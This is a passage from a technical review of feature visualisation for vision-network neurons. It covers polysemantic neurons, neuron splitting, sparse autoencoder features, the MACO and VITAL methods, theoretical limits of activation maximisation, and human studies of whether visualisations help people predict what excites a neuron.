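| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 |

The blend scores highest if the threshold is below about 0.41. Above that, a pure cat or a pure car scores higher. But activation maximisation finds only a local peak, so the result also depends on the starting image. With a threshold of 0.2, a starting image that is almost entirely cat does not activate the car detector, so the search does not move towards the car and ends on a pure cat, although the blend would score higher. With a threshold of 0.5, a search that starts near the equal blend stays there, even though a pure cat would score higher.

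If the search returns the cat, a reader would take the neuron for a cat detector and expect it to stay inactive for cars. Repeating the search from similar starting points would only reinforce this mistake. If removing the neuron made the network worse at recognising cars, the picture would not explain why.

The blend might mislead readers in a different way, by suggesting that the neuron needs a cat and a car together, or that it detects a furry machine, when either object is enough. A neuron that did need both could have the same visualisation, but the photographs that activate it most would show both objects, such as a cat sitting on a car. With a threshold of 0.2, the blend also activates the neuron about a quarter more than any photograph does, so its high activation is not evidence that it shows what the neuron detects.

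Starting one search from the average of each cluster would recover both the cat and the car at all three thresholds.

Visualisations of neurons in trained networks can show a single facet or a blend of several. Nguyen and colleagues mostly got one facet at a time when they visualised class neurons. Hesse and colleagues studied channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The similarity between its two lists of contributions is 0.47, just below their limit. They visualised the channel with the method of Fel and colleagues, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image, and got a blend of cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks.

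### Splitting a neuron by its top images

Once the top images fall into clusters, researchers can try to replace the neuron with a set of vectors, each more specific to one cluster. O'Mahony and colleagues did this in a late layer of Inception-V3 with 2,048 channels, using 130 ImageNet photographs from each class. For each neuron, they took the 100 top images and measured the distances between their activations across the whole layer. They merged the closest images into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until the remaining groups were further apart than a chosen threshold. They used the number of remaining groups as the number of clusters for k-means. After removing outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images, they averaged the activations in each cluster and scaled the result to length 1 to get what they call a concept vector.

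A concept vector is a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each neuron in the layer. An image's score in that direction is the dot product of its activations with the vector. A single neuron also corresponds to a direction, whose vector is zero for every other neuron.

Neuron 35 responded to apples and sports, and net-like patterns dominated three of its top images. Its ordinary visualisation was not interpretable. The visualisation for the apple vector showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the one for the sports vector showed large green areas like playing fields.

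In four questions, eight people then had to find the intruder among images from different vectors of the same neuron. All eight answered every question correctly. In another set of questions, they agreed with the researchers' labels 97 per cent of the time. People in this small sample could clearly tell the clusters apart. But removing outliers left only 52 of neuron 35's top 100 images, which partly explains why the clusters look so tidy.

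A concept vector also includes activity from every neuron in the layer. If most of the apple photographs have a white background, neurons that respond to white backgrounds contribute to the apple vector, even if neuron 35 does not respond to them. The vector's visualisation then shows what the apple photographs have in common, which may include features that do not activate neuron 35.

Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by clustering the images according to what caused the neuron's activation. For each top image, they calculate the contribution of every neuron i in the previous layer to the activation of neuron k:

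Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ.

The first factor is how active neuron i is, and the second is how strongly it affects neuron k. Suppose neuron k takes input from a fur detector with weight 2, a maze detector with weight 1 and a sky detector with weight 0. A dog under a bright sky might activate the three detectors at 3, 0 and 9, for contributions of 6, 0 and 0. The same dog indoors activates them at 3, 0 and 0, for the same contributions. A maze activates them at 0, 6 and 0, for contributions of 0, 6 and 0. Neuron k has an activation of 6 for all three images. Clustering by contributions groups the two dog images together and separates them from the maze, whereas the detectors' activations are very different for the two dog images.

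They applied the method to the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using 100 top images per neuron. To judge the clusters, they cropped each image to the part that excited the neuron and measured distances between the crops with CLIP. Clusters based on contributions were better separated than clusters based on the layer's activations in all three networks, with anywhere from two to five clusters. In ResNet-101, the contribution-based clusters were nearly as well separated as clusters made by using DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to compare the crops directly.

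It is less clear how many neurons need splitting. In ResNet-50, dividing the top images in two made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most neurons are fairly monosemantic, responding to one kind of thing. But three of the five neurons they drew at random from that network looked polysemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in the majority of the neurons they analysed in Inception-V3. The two studies used different networks and criteria, and any such count depends on how different two clusters must be to be treated as separate concepts.

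The method used by Dreyer and colleagues sorts images without changing the network, so it creates no new neuron to visualise. Hesse and colleagues create new neurons by making two copies of the polysemantic channel and deleting from each copy the inputs that mainly serve the other concept. Both copies keep the inputs that serve neither concept in particular, so those inputs count twice. A third channel collects them and the network subtracts it, which keeps the network's output the same.

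When the researchers split each channel they classed as polysemantic in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, the two new channels responded to their own class at an average of 114 and 125 per cent of the original channel's activation, and slightly negatively to the other class. Visualisations of the two halves of channel 1660 separated the clock from the cauliflower better than the original did, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock picture. The researchers suspect the two halves still share some inputs.

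This version needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. It clusters the contributions with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically, and divides each of the neuron's weights among the new subunits so that the shares add up to the original weight. The subunits' activations therefore add up to the original neuron's activation for every image.

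### Neurons and other directions

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compares neurons with directions chosen from the whole activation space, whereas splitting starts from individual neurons. It scores each direction by the average similarity of the five real images that activate it most. Its main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares two images by the activations they produce in a separate trained network.

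To check the measure, they used it to predict how people in an earlier experiment had answered when asked which image would excite a neuron. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, so the main analysis covers an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

The researchers ran k-means on the layer's activations for many images and used the cluster centres as directions. The top images for each of these directions were more similar to one another than the top images for each neuron, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. The advantage was largest for similarity in average colour and smallest for similarity in class label. Adding two neurons together usually gave a less uniform set of top images than the better neuron gave alone, although some pairs improved.

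The comparison somewhat favours the cluster centres, because images near a centre have similar activations across the whole layer, while a neuron's top images need only share one high value. Klindt and colleagues also found the same kind of gap in an untrained network, so the gap alone does not show that training stores concepts in directions that combine neurons. Training did change what excited both neurons and directions. Colour was the better predictor before training, and the class label was afterwards.

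### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a set of features. There are usually more features than neurons in the layer, but only a few are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each feature will be monosemantic. In the experiment by Klindt and colleagues, the autoencoder's features had more uniform top images than the neurons but less uniform ones than the k-means directions. The best average score was −0.0188 for the autoencoder's features and −0.0159 for the k-means directions, on an arbitrary scale.

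*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much bigger advantage for sparse autoencoder features over neurons in CLIP's image encoder. Its score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the neuron or feature. The best neuron scored 0.01 in each of the five layers tested. When the autoencoder had as many features as there were neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00.

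Some of this gap comes from the score itself, which rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly around zero, an ordinary image that leaves it at zero gets a weight of 0.5, and tens of thousands of such images outweigh the few that activate it most. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of unrelated photographs, however similar its top images are. Most images leave a sparse feature at zero and get no weight, so its score depends only on the images that activate it. The best feature's score also tends to rise with the number of features to choose from.

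People's majority answer matched the score in 79 per cent of 1,000 questions about which of two sets of top images was more uniform. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two sets' scores were close and 94 per cent when they were furthest apart.

Bağcı and colleagues made a fairer comparison on DINOv2, using the top images for every kind of unit. The table gives their coherence score, which is higher when a unit's top images are more alike, and the share of the variation in the layer's activations that each method reproduces.

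| Units | Coherence of top images | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 48% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 89% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 89% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 85% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 89% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90% |
| Split neurons (DUNE) | 64.9 | 100% |

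Five of the seven kinds of autoencoder had more uniform top images than the original neurons, and the other two had less uniform ones. Those five reproduced only 85 to 90 per cent of the variation, so a description of their features leaves out some of what the layer does. The JumpReLU version reproduced nearly all of it, but its features were less coherent than the original neurons.

The coherence score uses the model's own internal representation, so it might favour a method that clusters by the same model's activations. Three vision-language models, used as independent judges of the top images, gave similar rankings. They placed the same five autoencoders above the original neurons and the same two below. They ranked the split neurons second, behind a form of matrix factorisation that reproduced only 57 per cent of the variation.

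## Whether networks process visualisations as they process photographs

A synthetic image can excite a neuron in a different way from the photographs that excite it. A neuron that responds to cats takes input from many others, and the search might raise its activation through a combination of inputs that no photograph of a cat produces. The image could still look like a cat. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks to give misleading visualisations while behaving normally on photographs. They then checked whether an unaltered network also processes the two kinds of image differently.

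### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check used InceptionV1 and visualisations of neurons in its last layer, made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Each neuron in that layer corresponds to a known class, so its visualisation should resemble photographs of that class.

For any two images, the researchers recorded all the activations in a layer and computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets. If two cat photographs both activate fur and paw detectors strongly and wheel detectors weakly, the correlation is high. They calculated three averages for every layer:

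- s, for two photographs of the same class
- d, for two photographs of different classes
- v, for a visualisation and a photograph of its class.

The score for the layer is (v − d)/(s − d). It is 1 when the visualisation resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than unrelated photographs do. For example, hypothetical correlations of s = 0.30, d = 0.20 and v = 0.22 give a score of 0.2.

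InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that comparing all the validation photographs would take about 1,800 years. So they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each and compared only a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that photographs of a class were about as similar to visualisations of that class as to photographs of other things. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern.

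The late rise in scores is unsurprising, because the search maximises a neuron in the last layer and so has to produce something like that neuron's usual input. The low scores in the middle layers matter more. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its edges and colours, but some of these layers respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate those layers in the same way as a photograph of a cat.

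To test whether any unfamiliar image would get a low score, the researchers recalculated s and d with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. In both sets, the network still processed two photographs of the same class more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar content therefore does not explain the result. However, both sets consist of photographs with ordinary lighting and an ordinary mix of coarse and fine detail. Drawings or photographs with added noise would better match what is unusual about a visualisation.

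The researchers checked only InceptionV1 and note that other networks might give different results. VGG might do better than a vision transformer, for which the older method works poorly, but this is a guess.

### How much a low score matters

The correlation compares activations position by position, across 802,816 values in InceptionV1's largest layer (64 channels on a 112 by 112 grid). The same cat's face in two different corners activates the same channels at different positions, so the correlation could be low even though the same detectors respond. This also lowers the correlation between photographs, but probably by less, because photographs often have the main object near the middle, while visualisations tend to repeat a pattern all over the image. Summing each channel's activations over the grid before comparing images would remove the problem.

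A more basic objection is that a faithful picture need not resemble whole photographs. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and a neuron that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the check, although the neuron ignores the cows. They use the example to show that passing does not prove a visualisation trustworthy, but it also suggests that a low score does not prove one untrustworthy. A picture of grass alone would be more faithful to this neuron, yet it would probably score lower because it lacks the cows. It should still score above 0, because it would activate the same grass detectors as the cow photographs. The objection therefore does not easily explain scores near 0 through most of a network.

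The researchers conclude that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad claim to base on one method and ten class neurons in one network. Their more moderate practical advice is to use visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and to look at real images as well.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) studies concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activation space that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". It reports that, for six concepts, visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues were consistent with the patterns in prototypical real images. This is compatible with the path-similarity check, because a picture can contain recognisable parts of a boat and still produce unusual activations in the middle layers.

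### What a peak leaves open

Even if a search found the best possible image for a neuron, that image would reveal little about how the neuron responds to other images. For example, two neurons could each take a number x between 0 and 1 as input, with the first computing 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and the second 1 − 2·ReLU(0.5 − x). Both reach their maximum output of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1.

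| x | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons have their lowest activation at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1. Each is also flat over half the range, but a very slight slope there would make the lowest and highest points unique. Someone who knows only these two points cannot tell the neurons apart, yet at x = 0.5 one is inactive and the other is at its maximum. The safest guess for the activation at x = 0.5 is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both neurons.

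If x measured how bold an image's stripes are, the first neuron would respond only to bold stripes and the second to almost any stripes, even faint ones, but their visualisations would be the same.

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues generalise this example. They assume the user has the exact images with the highest and lowest activation, and both activation values, which is more than a visualisation normally provides. The user may apply any rule to predict the activation for other images. Guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for an arbitrary function. Whatever the rule predicts, some function has the same two extremes and differs from the prediction by at least half the range at some input.

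Knowing what kind of function it is often doesn't help.

| What the user knows about the function | What the extremes guarantee about other inputs |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one fitted to data | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It only rises or only falls | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
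| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Something, if the limit is low enough |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | Nothing better than the halfway guess in some cases |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | An exact prediction |
| It is constant | An exact prediction |

In the example, both neurons have a slope of 2 on half the range. If the user knew that the slope never exceeded 1.5, they could rule out both. If it never exceeded 1, the function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1.

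The surprising failure for linear functions occurs because the image that maximises such a function reveals only the signs of its weights, not their sizes. When each pixel can range from black to white, the maximising image makes a pixel white if its weight is positive and black if its weight is negative. For example, 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1.

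Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could make linear functions predictable, and fixing the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, does so. If the norm is fixed at ρ, the image that most activates a linear neuron with weights w and bias b is ρw/‖w‖, which shows the relative size of every weight. The neuron's highest and lowest activations are b + ρ‖w‖ and b − ρ‖w‖, which together give b and ‖w‖. The image and these two activations therefore fully determine what a first-layer neuron computes before ReLU. The same calculation does not work for deeper neurons because they aren't linear.

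The theorems describe the worst case, which may be uncommon in practice. For the two neurons in the table, predicting that the activation equals x gives an average error of 0.25 over all inputs, compared with 0.375 for always predicting 0.5. Knowing the extremes therefore improves predictions on average for these two functions, although it guarantees nothing at x = 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them.

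People can predict some neurons' responses from visualisations better than chance. The researchers see no contradiction with their argument, because a person's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit those neurons. There is no way to know in advance which neurons it suits. The argument also applies to top images, since two neurons can share their ten top images and respond differently to everything else.

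If the theory is a good guide to practice, neurons that behave more like linear functions should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 neurons in InceptionV1, starting each search from the neuron's top photographs. People had tended to find a neuron easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less over the first steps (the correlation between turning angle and interpretability was −0.36). But how far the search's whole path deviated from a straight line was unrelated to interpretability. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

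### Fixing the strength of each wave

A better method cannot escape the theorems if all it does is find a higher peak, but it might produce images that the network processes more like photographs. One candidate is magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), the method of Fel and colleagues that fixes the strength, or magnitude, of every wave in the image at its natural average. With r for the magnitudes and φ for the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall, the search is for

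φ* = argmax E[h(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))].

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random transformation that adds noise and crops the image to about a quarter of its size. h is the neuron's activation, and E is the average over the transformations. The researchers searched the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

An image made of waves with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, so natural magnitudes alone do not make an image natural. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a prediction, therefore overstates the method's effect when it says that MACO keeps images within the natural image distribution.

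Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' older method on 500 ImageNet classes. They measured the distance between each visualisation and photographs of its class, using the activations in the network's intermediate layers. They also gave the visualisations to six other classifiers. The table shows the distances and the six classifiers' average accuracy.

| Network | Distance, older method | Distance, MACO | Accuracy, older method | Accuracy, MACO |
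|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 | 38% | 91% |

FlexiViT is a vision transformer that works with patches of different sizes. MACO reduced the distance, the measure closest to the path-similarity check, by 19 to 40 per cent. The comparison includes no distances between photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap this closes.

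Much of the improvement came from the crops and the noise. In a separate test on FlexiViT, with distances on a different scale, the older method without its transformations produced images at a distance of 736 from photographs. MACO without crops or noise had a distance of 707, so fixing the magnitudes reduced the distance by only 4 per cent. Adding the crops and noise to MACO reduced it to 618, but also lowered the class neuron's activation from 11.7 to 5.1.

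Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image may not explain the network. A visualisation may have to depart from the magnitudes found in natural images to show that a neuron relies on something unexpected.

### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, goes further and matches the activations themselves to those of real images. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.85 for the image under construction, and of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for a real reference image. VITAL pairs the two lists by rank, so 0.95 gets the target 0.8, 0.90 gets 0.3, 0.85 gets 0.1 and 0.80 gets 0. The search then changes the image to reduce the squared differences from these targets. Only one position stays strongly active, which discourages the repeated patterns that fill many older visualisations. The matching does not depend on where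 activations occur in the reference, so a feature such as an ear may appear anywhere.

VITAL uses several reference images, usually 50, and averages their ordered lists. It repeats the matching for every channel in a few layers spread through the network. For a class neuron, the references are random photographs of the class.

The training patches used as references for a hidden neuron may share features that don't affect it, such as the grass behind an animal's ear. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron and assigns each earlier activation a share of the neuron's response.

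Görgün and colleagues tested class visualisations on five networks. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 with some design choices taken from transformers. The two vision transformers, ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, use patches of 16 and 32 pixels. The table below shows how often each network assigned a visualisation to the intended class.

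| Network | Older method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 89.6% |

The researchers also used CLIP to classify the images, which tests whether a different network recognises them. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the network under study had classified correctly.

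| Network | Older method | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ConvNeXt | 3% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| ViT-L-16 | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images about as well as photographs for three of the five networks. The results for the two transformers are quite different from each other, so they are not evidence that transformers in general are harder to visualise. In a CIFAR-10 version of the ResNet-50 experiment, CLIP recognised 78 per cent of VITAL's images, 11 per cent of the older method's and 85 per cent of the photographs.

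MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised 91 per cent of its images for a residual network. The two studies used different residual networks, image sizes and test classifiers, and the gap is so large that MACO's performance probably depends heavily on the settings.

VITAL's images are easier to recognise, but this is weak evidence about class neurons. The standard version chooses photographs by their label and matches their activations in earlier layers. It never uses the class neuron's activation or weights, so replacing those weights with random numbers would not change the picture. The picture shows how the earlier layers represent photographs of that class.

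The visualisations follow their references closely, even when the references are contaminated. When the researchers added 20 photographs from other classes to the references for ResNet-50, CLIP's accuracy on the visualisations fell from 67 to 47 per cent, but ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. A network's own classification is therefore a poor test of whether a visualisation is clean.

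Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance to class visualisations, which use the class neuron again. In the picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the stem disappeared and only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. The researchers take this to mean that the network relies on those features. They describe a trade-off between making pictures easy for people to understand and making them faithful to how the network reaches its output.

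Averaged over 90 hidden neurons in ResNet-50, a VITAL image produced a higher activation than one of the neuron's top 50 photographs 56 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an image from the older method and 26 per cent for a MACO image. The two lower figures are odd because those methods maximise activation, and Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations activated neurons in another ResNet-50 far more than photographs did. VITAL's advantage here may partly reflect poor settings for the other two methods.

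VITAL renders complex objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners poorly, and its images for "scorpion" and "water snake" in ViT-L-32 do not clearly show either animal.

Görgün and colleagues, who do not report the path-similarity check, compared activations in the layer before the output for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images fell in the middle of each breed's photographs, while those from the older method all fell at a single point away from the photographs. DeepInversion, another method that uses activation statistics, also produced images that fell among the right photographs. The dogs in them were hard to recognise, however, so similar late activations do not guarantee an intelligible picture.

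VITAL would probably do better than the older method on the full check, but partly because it is designed to match activations in several layers. The references could also still contain features that the neuron ignores, like the cows in the earlier example.

### Alternatives to maximising

Zhou and colleagues argue that MACO and VITAL, like older methods, are flawed because they look for a single best image instead of describing the whole range of images that excite a neuron. Their own method, EnergyDPS, draws varied samples from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The activation of the chosen feature guides each step. Using a diffusion model should keep the samples close to natural images, but it again makes it difficult to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

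Zhou and colleagues also criticise the use of top images. If a feature's activations follow a bell curve and a researcher keeps every image more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, about 83 per cent of those images will be below 3.5 standard deviations. Most of the evidence then comes from images just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change much of the selection. They instead weight images smoothly, by exp(βs(x)), which avoids a cut-off. In a two-dimensional toy example, they matched the average activation of the two approaches and found that the smooth weighting stayed closer to the original distribution. At the highest activation tested, its distance from the original was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the cut-off.

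*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) starts from real images instead. To explain a feature, it combines images that activate the feature strongly, maps of where the feature activates in them, images that activate it weakly, and reconstructions with its activation turned down or up. A model must then write a one-sentence description that distinguishes the strong images from the weak ones and agrees with the maps and reconstructions. The weak images supply some of the information that an activation peak leaves out. The method tests the description by using it to predict which of two new images activates the feature more.

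## Whether visualisations help people predict what excites a neuron

If a visualisation shows what the real images that excite a neuron have in common, someone who has studied the visualisation should be able to recognise a new image that excites the neuron. For example, if the visualisation is full of fur, they should predict that a photograph of a spaniel will excite the neuron more than one of a bridge. If the bridge excites it more, the visualisation has misled them. Prediction is therefore a fairly direct test of faithfulness, and a visualisation can pass it even if it doesn't look like a photograph overall.

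The result also depends on the viewer. A faithful visualisation can fail the test because nobody can make out what it shows, and people can choose the right photograph for reasons unrelated to the visualisation. So the tests need comparison groups who see a different kind of reference image, or none.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what excites neurons in the middle of a network, and believe they were the first to do so. Their paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used InceptionV1 and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues.

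In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly excite a neuron and nine that push its activation as low as possible. Between these were two ImageNet photographs, one with very high activation and one with very low activation. Participants chose the photograph they thought excited the neuron and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had no time limit and learned the right answer after each choice. The references were synthetic in some blocks, photographs in others, and absent in the rest.

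Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons in nine layers. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images and gave the highest confidence rating much more often.

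A second experiment used 80 neurons and 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience with such networks. It also tried showing fewer reference images. Later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main comparison online with nine of the original neurons. The table gives the accuracies ± two standard errors.

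| Experiment | People | Synthetic references | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine high and nine low references | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine high and nine low references | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one high reference only | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat, nine high and nine low references | 260 | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Guessing alone gives 50 per cent, so these percentages overstate how much the synthetic images help. If people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 82 per cent means they know the answer in 64 per cent of trials, and 92 per cent means they know it in 84 per cent. In the online repeat, the shares are 30 per cent for synthetic images and 68 per cent for photographs.

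The results for synthetic images also varied more, from 82 to 65 per cent with the same number of references. Differences in practice might explain this. Participants in the first experiment had 45 main trials with each kind of reference, while those in the online repeat had nine in total, and several people in the laboratory said that the feedback helped them learn what to look for. Expertise probably doesn't explain the difference, since experts and beginners did about equally well in the second experiment.

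### Answering by elimination

People can do well on this task without knowing what the neuron detects. If the low references include corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other photograph is probably the right answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by keeping the low references and replacing the high ones with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs show almost nothing about what excites the neuron, yet people still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

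Nobody has reported the same control for InceptionV1 with synthetic references, so it is hard to say how much of the 82 per cent came from elimination. But elimination can't explain the whole result, because participants who saw one high reference and no low references still scored 64 per cent with a synthetic image. They did learn something about the neurons from the visualisations, though not very much when there was only one.

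### Differences between neurons

Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in most layers of InceptionV1. Both worked reasonably well throughout the network, though accuracy was slightly lower in the earliest and latest of the nine layers. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to make the early layers easier, since neurons there respond to simple features such as stripes and colours. They suspect that the settings they used for every layer, including the term that rewards differences between images, made some of the synthetic images worse. One early neuron distinguished horizontal from vertical stripes, which was obvious from the photographs but surprisingly unclear from the synthetic images.

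Researchers often publish visualisations of the neurons that are easiest to interpret, so the first experiment included nine neurons hand-picked for their clear visualisations as well as 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for both kinds of reference (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small, though with only nine such neurons and ten participants, they could have missed a moderate effect. Photographs still helped people more than visualisations did, even on the hand-picked neurons.

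The easiest neurons seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. Two of the hardest neurons were hard with only one kind of reference image. For one, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For the other, the numbers were reversed. The researchers think the less helpful references were too varied for people to see what they had in common.

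This suggests that visualisations and photographs can complement each other, although with ten answers per neuron the result may partly be chance. It also shows why a low score does not prove that a picture is unfaithful, since a varied set of pictures could accurately represent a neuron with several facets and still leave people unsure what to look for.

Participants disagreed about how intuitive the visualisations were as explanations of what excites a neuron, and their average rating was neutral. Some found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret. Four said their gut feeling about the images was more reliable than careful study.

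### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argue that a visualisation can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a neuron. If the eyes alone excite it, a visualisation could show them without a face.

Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that people who understand what excites a neuron should be able to predict how its response changes when part of a photograph is covered.

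1. Take a photograph that strongly excites the neuron.
2. Cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16 per cent of the image, with the average colour of the pixels underneath.
3. Find the position of the square that lowers the activation most and the position that leaves it highest.
4. Show people both versions and ask which one excites the neuron more.

The experiment used 18 neurons from nine layers of InceptionV1. Five groups of 50 people took part online, and each group saw a different kind of reference. None of the groups saw low references.

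| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images and photographs together | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants did better with any kind of reference than with none, and no kind was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers also took the test and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the online participants.

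Simple rules did nearly as well as people with references. Choosing the version that left the most prominent object visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the version whose square covered the least varied part of the photograph. People without references may have used similar rules, which would explain why they did better than chance.

Even the modest gain from 60 to 67 per cent may not be entirely due to the references. People shown references had to repeat the practice questions until they got them all right. The group without references didn't have to, because their practice questions had no obvious answers. The groups with references were therefore better trained, and possibly more carefully selected.

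### Whether the tests are fair to visualisations

People did better than chance with visualisations in both tasks, but with photographs, which are much easier to obtain, they did clearly better in one task and equally well in the other. At face value, these results are discouraging for visualisations, though several features of the experiments could have put visualisations at a disadvantage.

Both tasks use extreme images. In the choice between two photographs, the right answer came from the top 110 of 50,000 and the wrong one from the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to make the task as easy as possible, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be for everyday images. Geirhos and colleagues showed that knowing a neuron's highest and lowest points may not reveal how it behaves in between.

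But extreme test images make the task easier with either kind of reference, so they do not obviously favour photographs. Testing the objection would require repeating the experiment with pairs whose activations are closer together, such as photographs at the 50th and 70th percentiles. The objection would be right if accuracy fell less with visualisations than with photographs. The results for covered photographs give some idea of how much harder such pairs might be, since accuracy tended to fall as the difference in activation became smaller.

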